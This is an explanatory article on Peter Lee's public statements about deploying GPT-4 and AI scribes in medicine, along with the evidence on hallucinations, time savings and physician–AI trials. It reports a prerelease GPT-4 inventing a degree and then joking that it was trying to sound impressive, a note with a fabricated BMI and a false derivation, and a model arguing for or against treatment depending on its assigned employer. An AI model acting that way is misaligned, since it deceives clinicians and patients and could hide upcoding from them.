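# Peter Lee's public statements on responsible deployment of AI in healthcare

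## Who is Peter Lee, and how did he come to speak about AI in medicine?

Peter Lee is a computer scientist who spent 16 years at Microsoft and became one of the best-known voices on the use of large language models in medicine. A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers requests in ordinary language. In 2022 Lee received secret access to one of these systems, GPT-4, about six months before its developer, Microsoft's partner OpenAI, released it in March 2023. Lee, Goldberg and Kohane (2023) write in *The AI Revolution in Medicine* that both companies assigned him to find out how GPT-4 and its successors might affect healthcare and medical research. Lee has discussed the question publicly ever since, in that book, a leading medical journal, speeches, interviews and a podcast series. He is not a physician, and he made these statements while working for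 Microsoft, which sells AI tools to hospitals.

### Career

Lee's academic work had little to do with medicine. He joined Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 1987 and, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Peter Lee, PhD*, headed its computer science department from 2005 to 2008. He worked on software reliability, security, and compilers, the programs that turn human-written code into instructions a machine can run. Edge, a website for essays and conversations by scientists, credits him as a co-developer of proof-carrying code. With this technique, a program comes with a formal proof that it obeys certain safety rules. The receiving computer checks the proof before running the program, so nobody has to trust the programmer. Language model output has no such proof, and much of Lee's later advice to doctors is about what to do without one.

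Lee went from Carnegie Mellon to DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where he set up an office for machine learning, data science and computational social science. He joined Microsoft in 2010. According to the publisher's biographical note for the book by Lee and colleagues, he had worked on medical AI for six years by 2023, which puts the start around 2017. He ran a unit called Microsoft Healthcare, and the technology news site GeekWire reported that in 2020 the company also put him in charge of Microsoft Research, its worldwide group of laboratories. A later GeekWire report dates his leadership of the laboratories to September 2022. Either way, he ran them for nearly all of the time he spent testing GPT-4 before its release.

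In March 2026, Lee handed Microsoft Research to Igor Tsyganskiy and became President, Microsoft Science, a role he said would cut his management duties and leave more time for technical work. Microsoft's web pages from that year use the new title, even on material he recorded under the old one. In October, Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft's departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team* that Lee was leaving the company and expected to advise Mercedes's Formula 1 team on AI, on a one-year contract with an option for a second. Lee told the reporter that racing and healthcare both require well-trained people to make rapid, consequential decisions with too little information.

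He also has standing in medicine. According to his Microsoft biography, he is a member of the National Academy of Medicine and sits on the Mayo Clinic's board of trustees and the board of the Kaiser Permanente School of Medicine. *Time* magazine named him one of the 100 most influential people in health in 2024.

### Language models and hallucinations

A model such as GPT-4 learns by predicting the next fragment of text an enormous number of times. When a prediction is poor, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers. Further training makes it behave like an assistant. It answers a question by continuing the conversation one fragment at a time, and it does not look anything up unless its developers connect it to a search engine or a database.

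Lee, Bubeck and Petro (2023) explain in *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), that GPT-4 was not trained specifically for medicine. It learned only from openly available internet material, which included medical texts and research papers but no hospital's private records. It still answered more than 90% of questions from the US medical licensing exam correctly.

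The same process can produce fluent text whether or not the content is true. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and the NEJM article gives an example. After asking about the diabetes drug metformin, a user asked how the system had learned so much. The reply listed a master's degree in public health, volunteer work with diabetes nonprofits and a family history of the disease. When the user questioned the degree, the next reply began "Just messing around, trying to sound impressive". These replies came from a prerelease version in December 2022, and the public version no longer produced them.

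Lee and colleagues worried more about subtle errors than about easily spotted ones like the invented degree, because GPT-4 stated both with equal confidence. They told readers to verify what GPT-4 writes. They also showed that a new GPT-4 session, given the transcript, could identify the false claim about the degree.

Lee regarded hallucination as more than a defect. In a 2023 Microsoft Research podcast interview, he said the tendency to fabricate seemed related to the capacity for informed guessing, which doctors need when a case has no known answer. If this conjecture is right, developers may struggle to remove fabrication without damaging the ability to guess. In a 2025 discussion with his coauthors, published by Microsoft Research, he reported that hallucination rates in basic models had fallen dramatically. Newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering,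 were hallucinating more than the simpler ones at the time.

Lee has repeatedly warned clinicians not to think of GPT-4 as a traditional computer. In *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2023), an interview with the nonprofit Institute for Healthcare Improvement, he said that if a computer is a machine with "perfect memory recall and perfect calculation", then "these things aren't computers". People have good reason to trust a calculator or a records database, and they may extend that trust to a chatbot that has not proved as reliable. Lee said the 2023 system made elementary mistakes in basic statistics, and that one of his coauthors found it repeatedly failed to square a term when calculating a correlation. At a University of Washington lecture covered by GeekWire, he said it also had trouble with Sudoku puzzles, because solving them requires going back over earlier answers.

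The warning corrects one misunderstanding but may encourage people to think of GPT-4 as a person. Lee called it a "reasoning engine" that errs as people do, and he quoted the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick's suggestion to think of ChatGPT as an intern. But GPT-4 made up a degree and then joked about it, which interns do not usually do. Lee acknowledged in the 2023 podcast that people cannot help sensing feelings in these systems, much as they cannot will away an optical illusion. His own writing is inconsistent on this point. In the first chapter of the book he describes using GPT-4 as "nurturing a relationship", and seven pages later he calls it "still just a computer system".

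### How the book began

Lee was initially skeptical of GPT-4. In *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, the introduction to his 2025 podcast series, he recalls that when OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Sam Altman first presented the model to him, he thought their claims could not be true. He was annoyed when colleagues at Microsoft Research were amazed by it, because he felt the technology was duping them. He then grew concerned because Microsoft was about to make "a big bet" on something he did not believe in.

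Using the system himself changed Lee's mind, but a demonstration by Brockman had already puzzled him. GPT-4 was answering multiple-choice questions from a high-school biology exam, and when Brockman asked it to explain an answer, its explanation used cause and effect to rule out wrong answers. Lee had thought this impossible for a language model. He asked his colleague Eric Horvitz, who was sitting beside him, where the causal analysis was coming from, and Horvitz said he had no idea. An explanation that reads like causal reasoning is not strong evidence that a model reasons causally, and the book leaves open whether GPT-4 does.

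Lee had access by the end of summer 2022. He began with medical experiments, soon felt out of his depth, and called Isaac "Zak" Kohane, a pediatric endocrinologist who chairs the Department of Biomedical Informatics at Harvard Medical School. Kohane remembers thinking that the story was "too good to be true" but that he had to look.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on an older and weaker model, on November 30, 2022. Three or four days later, by Lee's account in the 2025 discussion, a colleague who ran a clinic emailed him to say how well it was working. The clinic's receptionist was using ChatGPT to write after-visit notes to patients. Other doctors and nurses sent Lee's laboratories similar messages. Lee says the email set off "a huge internal discussion" at a time when he and Kohane already knew about hallucinations, and the two decided that somebody should write down what the technology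 could and could not do. He says he no longer remembers the exact timing. It was too late to settle the rules before clinics used the technology, because one was already sending patients AI-written notes. Lee does not mention a clinician checking them.

Kohane feared that he and Lee would write something unreadably academic, so he recruited Carey Goldberg, a medical journalist who had just left her job as Boston bureau chief of Bloomberg News. They wrote in secret, before GPT-4 was public, so they had to guess how people would use it. The prologue argues that GPT-4 could greatly improve medicine, that its risks call for very wide testing and public understanding of its limits, and that work on broad access should begin at once.

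*The AI Revolution in Medicine* makes the case through a fictional hospital resident who consults GPT-4 all day, and it says everything in the scene is within GPT-4's documented abilities. That claim is generous, because the fictional GPT-4 cites a recently published study and reads the latest lab results, while a real transcript in the next chapter shows that the model's knowledge ended in September 2021. A hospital would have had to connect it to journals and patient records first.

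Lee writes in his opening chapter that he asked the early model to impersonate Kohane in a conversation with Kohane's elderly mother, partly because he wondered whether AI could keep his own ailing father company. The model replied that this would be deceptive and unfair to both of them. Lee says this "scolding" led him to spend more time with his father. The exchange helps explain why Lee, a technologist hired to assess a product, talks so often about empathy.

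### His main statements

Lee's public statements on the subject are most concentrated in 2023. That year he gave an interview on a medical journal's podcast, NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *The GPT-4 Episode* (2023), and a speech to healthcare professionals at the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's annual forum, which the trade publication Fierce Healthcare covered in *It can be life or death* (2023). The next large body of statements is Microsoft Research's podcast series *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited* (2025). The 2024 publications that Microsoft lists alongside the series are by Goldberg and Kohane, so their arguments should not be credited to Lee.

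| Date | Statement | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Lecture reported by GeekWire | GPT-4's abilities and errors; relief from paperwork |
| March 2023 | Podcast interviews with NEJM AI Grand Rounds and Microsoft Research | The partnership with OpenAI; trust, risk and regulation |
| March 30, 2023 | NEJM article by Lee and colleagues | Worked examples in note-taking, exam questions and consultation |
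| April 2023 | Book by Lee and colleagues | The full case for GPT-4 in medicine, with its dangers |
| 2023 | Interview with the Institute for Healthcare Improvement | Patients' use of AI, empathy and bias |
| December 2023 | Forum speech reported by Fierce Healthcare | Advice to do one's own work first and use AI as a "second set of eyes" |
| From March 6, 2025 | Podcast series from Microsoft Research | What the book got right, got wrong and missed |

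His general position comes from the book's epilogue, which he read aloud in the podcast's final episode, published by Microsoft Research. The passage says society can constrain or even kill AI out of fear, submit to it and let it replace people, or start shaping it now so that people and machines together accomplish what neither could alone. It favors the third option and ends with "The choice is in our hands".

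Few people in medicine would argue for either of the other two, so the passage settles less than it seems to. The hard disputes are about who does the shaping and how much constraint it involves. Lee has also suggested that one of the options is not really available. "There is no stopping this now," he told the forum in December 2023, and he wrote much the same in his 2025 introduction. He plans research in a similar way, asking what will inevitably be true in the future and working backwards. But his company is investing in the outcome he calls inevitable, which affects how much weight his prediction carries.

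### His interest in the matter

The NEJM article says "we admit our bias as employees of the entities that created GPT-4", and then predicts that doctors and patients will use chatbots more and more. Lee wrote it with Sébastien Bubeck, who also worked at Microsoft Research, and Joseph Petro, who worked at Nuance, the Microsoft subsidiary that makes the note-writing software later called DAX Copilot. Most of the article's evidence consists of examples they ran on a version of GPT-4 that outside doctors could not use. They reran the examples on the public version and printed the results in an appendix, so readers could check those.

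Lee also spoke openly about the commercial side. In the 2023 Microsoft podcast, he said back-office functions are "bread and butter for Microsoft's businesses", and gave this as one reason to expect GPT-4 to make a difference in healthcare. His safety argument and the company's sales argument therefore both support beginning with paperwork.

The book says that neither Harvard Medical School, Microsoft nor OpenAI had editorial control, but the authors depended on the companies for access. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes in the foreword that he and Microsoft's chief technology officer decided to let a small number of people try GPT-4 early. Kohane, Lee's coauthor on the book, is also listed on the first page of the NEJM article as a guest editor of the journal's series on AI in medicine.

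None of this makes Lee wrong, but it affects how far readers can rely on his word alone. His claims about what GPT-4 can do favor his employer and need support from people who do not work there. His warnings mostly go against his employer's interests. In March 2023, just after GPT-4 launched, he said that nobody yet knew whether it would make the difference in healthcare, and that earlier waves of technology had disappointed medicine "over and over again". Those admissions are easier to believe, although such candor also makes a speaker's other claims more persuasive.

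## Why did Lee want AI to start with clinical paperwork, and has it worked?

Lee's first reason was the amount of paperwork facing doctors and nurses. In March 2023 he told GeekWire that it was "just dreadful", and that of all GPT-4's possible uses in medicine, he thought most about relieving this burden. Two years later he opened *The reality of generative AI in the clinic*, a podcast episode with the physicians Sara Murray and Christopher Longhurst, by reading a passage from his book that calls everyday healthcare work "a crushing slog of filling out and handling paperwork". Longhurst, an executive at UC San Diego Health, said a busy primary care clinician there spends one to two hours of what doctors call "pajama time" finishing up after clinic, mostly on notes.

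His other reason was risk. According to Fierce Healthcare's paraphrase of his December 2023 speech, most early uses of large language models were administrative and not clinical because of hallucinations. But a visit note is both administrative and clinical. Longhurst pointed out that the next doctor reads it and that hospitals use it for billing, compliance and legal purposes. A false statement in a note can therefore affect a patient's treatment, though later and less visibly than a wrong diagnosis from a chatbot.

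In the 2025 discussion with his coauthors, published by Microsoft Research, Lee said his prediction that AI would write notes was "not a hugely risky" one, because many clinics already employed human scribes and some companies had phone banks of scribes in India listening in.

### How an ambient scribe writes a note

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to review. Microsoft's version was called DAX Copilot when most of the studies below took place. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026) describes how Stanford connected it to Epic, a widely used electronic health record (the software in which a clinic or hospital keeps patients' records):

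1. The clinician tells the patient about the recording and starts it in a phone app.
2. The software turns the conversation into text, and a language model selects and rewrites what belongs in a note.
3. Within minutes of the end of the recording, draft text appears in four sections: the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan.
4. The clinician corrects the draft and signs it. A separate section records that the patient was notified and that the clinician reviewed the text.

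The scribe can only work from what people say aloud. Murray, the chief health AI officer at UC San Francisco, said nurses would have to start announcing blood pressures and pain scores to use it. Hospital wards are also harder than clinics, because doctors there often make decisions hours after the conversation, when test results arrive. Her health system therefore began with outpatient clinics.

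Nuance was selling a note-taking system called Dragon Ambient eXperience, or DAX, before GPT-4 was public. Matthew Lungren, a Microsoft colleague of Lee's, said in the podcast series that products of this kind long needed a person to decide which parts of a transcript belonged in the note, which "can't scale". Language models automated that step. Nuance was already adding GPT-4 to its system in March 2023, and the new version became DAX Copilot. In March 2025 Microsoft combined it with a dictation product under the name Dragon Copilot. Studies use all three names, and Vanderbilt's account of its rollout, *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, describes DAX as "rebranded".

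### The example in the NEJM article

Lee and colleagues illustrated note-writing with a transcript from a public dataset. In it, a clinician sees Meg, a 20-year-old college runner with an eating disorder, and weighs her while she faces away from the scale, without saying the number. GPT-4's draft note gave her a body-mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height, of 14.8, though nothing in the transcript supports that figure.

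They then opened a new session, pasted in the transcript and the note, and asked for any facts in the note that were not explicitly in the transcript. The reply listed the BMI, the unspecified signs of malnutrition and heart trouble, and the unspecified blood tests. Lee and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 had spotted the hallucination. That is generous, because the reply treated the number as real. It described the BMI as "calculated from her weight and height" and advised crediting it to the clinician's measurement or estimate.

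The clinician then supplied a weight of 87 lb, and GPT-4 revised the note to say that this weight and a height of 5 ft 5 in resulted in a BMI of 14.8. They do not:

BMI = 703 × weight in pounds ÷ (height in inches)² = 703 × 87 ÷ 65² = 14.5

At a BMI of 14.8, Meg would weigh about 89 lb. The difference is too small to change her treatment, but the revision made the error harder to notice because it kept the original note's unexplained number and added a false derivation.

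Other unsupported statements remained after the check. According to the note, the clinician discussed possible hospitalization with Meg and her mother, but nobody in the transcript mentions hospitalization, and the transcript ends with the clinician proposing to bring the mother in. The note also states that Meg "denies feeling suicidal". When the clinician asked, Meg answered that she was busy and not concerned about happiness, which is not a denial, and a doctor who relied on the note might not ask again. The revision also added that one blood test was to assess "her anemia", which nobody had diagnosed.

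One example cannot establish an error rate. But Lee and colleagues chose this one to show a model checking its own work, and they wrote in the caption that GPT-4 "corrected the note". The second session usefully pointed out gaps that the clinician could fill, but it used the same model and, like the first session, treated the BMI as having a source. A clinician who took its list as complete would have signed a false note.

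Lee and colleagues reported that the public version of GPT-4 no longer produced the BMI hallucination or invented a degree, but they warned that its behavior could later get better or worse. They also asked how much fact checking such notes would need beyond ordinary proofreading. Time spent checking would reduce any time the notes save.

### Do ambient scribes save time?

The best test of Microsoft's scribe, DAX Copilot, found no clear time saving. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to DAX Copilot, to a competing scribe called Nabla, or to their usual way of working for two months from November 2024. Compared with the usual-care group, time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla and by 1.7% with DAX Copilot. The DAX Copilot result could be due to chance, and is compatible with anything from a 9.4% saving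 to a 5.9% increase. Physicians used DAX Copilot in only a third of their visits, which would dilute any benefit.

The physicians with DAX Copilot did report feeling better. They scored about 40 points lower on a 400-point task load scale and also improved on measures of burnout and exhaustion. These were secondary outcomes, and because the physicians knew whether they had a scribe, their expectations may account for some of the improvement.

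Two other randomized trials also found improvements in well-being. One, described in UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, involved 66 clinicians. Exhaustion fell but professional fulfillment did not rise significantly, according to Consultant360, a medical news site. The other, by Chowdhury and colleagues, compared two scribes and found less burnout and less time on notes, according to Sucharitrak's 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*. The review also reports that the trial by Lukac and colleagues found a 9.5% reduction in note time, but does not mention that only Nabla achieved it.

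The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, including Murray, 2026), is observational. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic centers, 1,809 of whom received an AI scribe (DAX Copilot or one of two competitors), and compared changes over time between clinicians with and without one. Having a scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care, a reduction of about 10%. Work outside scheduled hours, the pajama time that Lee's argument depends on, did not change significantly. Clinicians who used a scribe in at least half their visits spent 27 fewer minutes on documentation, but only about a third of those with access used it that often. At four of the five centers clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

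*Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* reports on 3,442 physicians whose average note time fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit after they began using a scribe. Note time also fell among colleagues without a scribe, from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, which leaves a saving of about 12 seconds per visit.

Hospitals and vendors often publicize more favorable figures. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) also reports that pajama time fell by "up to" 16.6%, which is the best result, not the typical one. Microsoft's July 2024 survey of 879 clinicians was about its own product, so it should not count as independent evidence. Clinicians can misjudge their time savings even without a vendor involved. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most participants reported saving hours a week outside clinic, but computer logs showed that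 note writing fell by only 13.6 minutes a day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The logs covered only frequent users, who had the most to gain.

Lee's coauthors interpreted the early results differently. In the 2025 discussion published by Microsoft Research, Kohane said doctors were adopting scribes because they made work more pleasant, not because they saved time. He suspected that doctors in trials knew someone was monitoring them and checked the drafts with unusual care, which used up any time saved. Goldberg suspected that scribes did save time. Doctors had told her that scribes cut their "pajama time" (after-hours paperwork), and she had watched a physician test two scribes with a patient who talked for half an hour about vacations and other matters. Both scribes picked out what was medically relevant.

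Later evidence partly supports both Goldberg and Kohane. Goldberg was right that the technology saves some time, though less than her anecdotes suggest. Kohane's explanation implies that close observation would show little saving, but Tan and Heng (2026) did find one in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*. Observers in Singapore timed nine clinicians over 169 consultations, and documentation took 15% less time with a hospital-built scribe. The clinicians also spent more of the visit looking at their patients, which supports Kohane's view of why doctors like the technology. Total time per patient did not change significantly.

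Kohane expected doctors to inspect the drafts less once the monitoring stopped, "for the better and for the worse". If he is right, some of the time saved would come from checking less for errors.

### Errors in the notes

AI scribes do make errors. Physicians in the trial by Lukac and colleagues said they saw clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" with both products. In an Australian hospital trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, clinicians accepted 58% of scribe outputs without changes, although some outputs contained hallucinated or incorrect statements. The 58% is hard to interpret, since clinicians may leave a draft unchanged because it is accurate or because they did not read it closely.

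*One note in three* (2026), by Fox and colleagues, gives a more direct count. They examined notes from three commercial scribes and recorded 618 findings in 17 subcategories. Several findings can describe the same error, so the number of distinct errors is lower. The products are anonymous, so the results can't show how Microsoft's performed. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) reports that the scribes processed 142 consultations. It also describes one of the errors, from a test scenario in which a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then decided on a wrist brace, but the note recorded the splint as applied. GPT-4 made a similar mistake with Meg's mother in 2022, when it treated a proposed conversation as one that had taken place.

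### AI-drafted replies to patients

Lee also expected AI to help with messages, but a randomized study went against his prediction. Longhurst said his hospital worked with Epic and Microsoft to have GPT draft replies using the patient's message and parts of the medical record. Clinicians could edit the draft or write a reply from scratch, but they had no button to send the draft unread. Groups of early and late adopters took turns with the tool, month by month, so researchers could compare replies written with and without it over the same period.

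Longhurst had expected it to save time but said "I was wrong". Replies still took about 30 seconds each, but they became more empathetic in tone and two to three times longer, and physicians said the work was less mentally taxing. A Stanford study that Sucharitrak summarizes also found no effect on time but did find lower workload and exhaustion, though it had no comparison group.

Longhurst's figures of 30 messages a day at 30 seconds each add up to only 15 minutes, so even perfect drafts that needed no reading would have left most of the evening's work still to do. He now thinks AI can save more time on administrative tasks, including notes. He also expects drafts to be more useful to nurses who answer many routine questions than to specialists with unusual cases.

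Lee was puzzled by this result. In the final episode of the Microsoft Research series, he wondered whether it fitted Ethan Mollick's argument that AI makes individuals more productive without benefiting their organizations. He said Microsoft had seen this with its programmers, who each wrote 20 to 30% more code without a similar gain for a 25-person team. He conceded that he and his coauthors had been "maybe even fixated on the individual doctor or nurse or patient", and that he had never stepped back to consider the whole care team or health system.

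The concession usefully corrects the book, but it does not explain Longhurst's result. Mollick describes individual gains that disappear at the level of the organization, whereas Longhurst found no time savings for individual clinicians. Mollick's argument fits scribes better, since a doctor who saves 16 minutes on notes may spend them on other work without the clinic seeing many more patients. Lee suggested that doctors might even see 20% fewer patients a day and use the time to coordinate care, so that each patient's treatment finished sooner. He offered no evidence for this, and Goldberg said in the same conversation that she knew of no sign yet that AI was shortening patients' treatment or making physicians more efficient.

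### Who pays, and for what?

Lee had doubted the business case from the start. In the earlier 2025 discussion, published by Microsoft Research, he said he had "some internal disagreements" over whether Microsoft should make a scribe product. He would have preferred 50 other companies to build scribes on Microsoft's cloud without Microsoft competing against them, though Microsoft stood to earn money under either plan. He also did not expect hospitals to pay for something that brought in no extra revenue, but he admitted that so far he had "been proven wrong".

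Scribes may bring in a little revenue. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated an extra $167 a month for each clinician with access, before subtracting the cost of the software. Some of that may have come from seeing more patients, about one extra every two weeks. Fuller notes may also have let clinics bill visits at higher rates. A higher bill is legitimate when the notes record work that doctors did but previously left out, but fuller notes also make it easier to charge for things that did not happen.

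Lee said a dermatologist once froze a growth off his cheek while a human scribe took notes. Lee later read in the note that the growth had prevented him from safely wearing a COVID mask, which nobody had discussed during the visit. That reason came with a billing code that allowed full reimbursement. Lee called this a classic case of upcoding, which means recording something that earns a higher payment than the visit justifies, and said he strongly suspected an AI scribe would not have done it.

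Lee's suspicion is plausible for a scribe with no instructions about billing, but he had not tested it. Goldberg replied that it depended on the values programmed into the software. Kohane agreed with Lee about the scribes of the time but expected that to change, because most hospitals were losing money and upcoding was "standard operating procedure". If AI interfered with upcoding, he said, hospitals would have it adjusted. Murray's hospital was already looking at whether scribes could draft billing codes for clinicians to check.

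Kohane had tested how easily a model's advice shifts with its assigned role. He and several colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a boy who was short but not abnormally so, with growth hormone levels that were low but not absent. When they told GPT-4 that it was a pediatric endocrinologist, it wrote an argument for growth hormone treatment. In a separate session, they told it that it worked for the insurance company, and it wrote an argument against treatment. Kohane, himself a pediatric endocrinologist, thought the science better supported the insurer's argument, since the treatment adds only a couple of inches over many years and has other drawbacks. The treatment also costs tens of thousands of dollars a year.

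This was one case, and people also argue for whoever employs them, though a patient can usually find out who employs a doctor. Kohane worried that instructions like these would move into system prompts, the standing directions a company gives a model before anyone types a question. A hospital that wanted higher bills might then need to change only one sentence in its AI scribe's instructions, and the patient and the doctor signing the note might not see the change.

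## Who does Lee say should answer for a medical decision made with AI?

Lee's recommendation in his December 2023 speech, as quoted by Fierce Healthcare, was "for the human doctor or nurse to do your own work" and only then to use generative AI as a "second set of eyes". A doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis can compare it with the AI's answer and is still plainly the person who made the decision. Lee was describing how to work, not who should pay for a mistake, but his advice leaves the clinician answerable. He said this was his recommendation "today", so he was not offering it as a permanent rule.

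The book had predicted that AI would catch errors such as wrong drug doses. In the 2025 discussion with his coauthors, published by Microsoft Research, Lee said he had expected to see a lot more of this by then, but he had mostly anecdotes. In one, Roxana Daneshjou, a Stanford dermatologist, noticed that the instructions from her daughter's emergency visit gave the wrong dose of Tylenol. She asked ChatGPT to check the document for mistakes, and its reply identified the dose.

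Kohane told a more serious story in the final episode from Microsoft Research. His former student Atul Butte had been diagnosed with a rare tumor, and Kohane entered the diagnosis and the tumor's mutations into GPT-4 to ask about treatment. The reply cast doubt on the diagnosis because those mutations were not characteristic of that tumor. Butte had been misdiagnosed, and his treatment changed. Stories like these show that a model can catch important errors, but not how often it misses one or raises a false alarm. Goldberg complained that no institution was collecting good or bad experiences.

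### How his view changed by 2025

In the final episode, Goldberg asked Lee whether he would accept a physician who did not use generative AI. Lee said he would want the doctor to use it for a complex or mysterious case, and he would use it himself, if only to understand his chart. He did not see why anyone would not do that now. He still called it a second opinion, which fits his earlier advice. But in 2023 he was telling doctors how to use AI cautiously, and by 2025 he thought a doctor with a hard case needed a reason not to use it.

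He went further in the earlier discussion published by Microsoft Research, saying that there would always be a need for human doctors, but "not for their skills", which machines would increasingly replace. He predicted a "flip", after which patients would object if a doctor tried to do something without the computer. People would still want the comfort of an authority figure they trusted, and Lee was unsure whether they would ever see a machine that way. Kohane later said that his mother, born in 1927, would never have accepted a machine in that role, but that he was surprised by how many people trusted AI as a mental health counselor.

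This prediction fits badly with the advice to do one's own work first. If the machine has the skill and the doctor provides the reassurance, patients can no longer take a doctor's signature to mean that someone able to spot a mistake has looked for one.

### How to judge a general-purpose tool

The NEJM article had already raised the harder problem of evaluating a tool with many uses. Lee and colleagues noted that earlier medical AI did one narrow task within a "precisely defined operating envelope". Researchers can test a program that reads mammograms on mammograms. GPT-4 could draft a note, explain a lab result or discuss a diagnosis, and doing one of these well is little evidence that it will do another well. Lee and colleagues asked how to evaluate such a tool, what performance is acceptable and how much checking its output needs, but left all three questions open. The body-mass index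 error in the article's own example shows why the checking matters.

The article also said that GPT-4 "generally provides useful responses" to the sort of question one doctor asks another in a corridor. It gave an example about lung disease but no success rate. Stanford HAI's *How Well Do Large Language Models Support Clinician Information Needs?* (2023), published a day later, described a test using 64 questions that Stanford clinicians had asked while caring for patients, such as whether ibuprofen and acetaminophen differ in their effect on blood sugar. Twelve clinicians compared GPT-4's answers with reports that a specialist service had prepared from patient records. They rated 93% of the answers safe, but only 41% agreed with the report closely enough to lead to the same action. The clinicians could not tell whether another 29% did.

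Answers also varied when the researchers repeated a question. One reply said that the two painkillers did not differ significantly, and another suggested that each might affect blood sugar slightly.

Millenson (2023), in *Forbes*, contrasted the 41% with the NEJM article's claim and concluded that passing an exam does not necessarily make a good doctor. He also disclosed that two of the Stanford researchers had cofounded a company selling a similar answer service. Microsoft employees also worked on the study, including Lee's colleagues Horvitz and Lungren.

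The full paper, *Evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* (Dash, Thapa and colleagues, 2023), gives a lower figure. It used 66 questions and counted an answer as agreeing with the report only if more than six of the twelve physicians said so. Thirteen GPT-4 answers agreed, or about 20%. Fifteen disagreed, three could not be assessed, and 35 produced no majority. No majority judged any answer harmful, but the physicians barely agreed with one another about what counted as harm. Nine GPT-4 answers cited references that were at least partly invented, compared with two from the older GPT-3.5.

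The 41% and 20% are not accuracy rates, because the reports drew on Stanford's own records, which GPT-4 had no access to, and their analyses often covered few patients. The study is better evidence on the NEJM article's question about checking. If twelve physicians with a reference answer often cannot agree on whether a reply matches it, one busy physician without a reference answer will struggle to check a reply.

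Newer models do much better on tests of this kind. A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* compared three general-purpose models with two products built for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that the general models scored 77% to 88% on realistic healthcare scenarios, while the clinical products scored about 62%. The general models also did better on questions from practicing physicians. In the 2025 discussion, Lee recalled wondering, when the book came out, whether medicine would need specially trained models. This study suggests that specialization adds little if the underlying general model is weaker.

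AI did less well on a medical test that Microsoft Research itself released in June 2026. The strongest model got only about four in ten tasks right, according to the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网) in *微软研究院打造的医疗AI"考场* (2026). In April, researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center reported that an OpenAI model had beaten emergency doctors at diagnosis (Dose of AI, *The proof problem*, 2026). Both results can be true because the tasks differ. According to Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026), many claims of "superhuman" performance rest on narrow tests that leave out the missing information and interruptions of ordinary care. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather, in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (2026), want tests to examine how a system reaches its answer and whether each step is safe.

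In 2025, Lee was dissatisfied with how medical AI was evaluated. He said the best measure available when he wrote his book was a score on the medical licensing exam, and that evaluation "hasn't gotten that much deeper" since. His criticism was fair at the time, but researchers have since built harder tests. They still have much less evidence on whether patients end up healthier.

### Does a human in the loop make the decision better?

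A human in the loop is a person who reviews the AI's output before it takes effect. The arrangement assumes that the person will accept good advice and reject bad advice. On Lee's podcast Sébastien Bubeck, his coauthor on the NEJM article and by then at OpenAI, described a study that casts doubt on this. Lee thought Bubeck was saying something profound but could not decide what it was. Bubeck was evidently quoting from memory, and his figures differ from those of the published trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*:

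| | Bubeck's figure | Published median score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without ChatGPT | about 75% | 74% |
| Doctors with ChatGPT | 80% | 76% |
| ChatGPT alone | 90% | 92% |

The middle row matters most. In Bubeck's account, ChatGPT helped doctors somewhat, but the trial found no clear benefit. The estimated gain was 2 percentage points, and the data are compatible with effects from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain.

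Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4, through ChatGPT. Both groups could use their normal references. They had an hour to work through up to six cases. The cases were based on real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have seen them in training. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored all of this without knowing who had written each answer, so the percentages measure the quality of the physicians' reasoning, not just how often they got the diagnosis right.

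GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians working without it, but researchers had refined its instructions in advance, and doctors had already examined the patients and picked out the relevant facts. Goh and colleagues warn against taking the result as support for diagnosis without a physician. They suggest that poor prompting may explain why doctors gained so little from using it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial did not test that explanation. On the podcast, Kohane guessed that supplying the context takes so much mental effort that it interrupts the doctor's own thinking.

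Later trials found that AI can help doctors. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians made decisions about treatment and testing, and those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, came closest to testing Lee's advice. They reused the cases from the trial by Goh and colleagues with 70 new clinicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own assessment with the clinician's. One group saw the AI's answer first, while the other worked alone before consulting the AI, as Lee recommends. Average scores were 85% with AI first and 82% with AI second, a difference that could be due to chance. The group that worked alone first had scored 75% before seeing the AI's answer. Some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again, which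 the trial couldn't rule out because it had no group that took a second look without AI.

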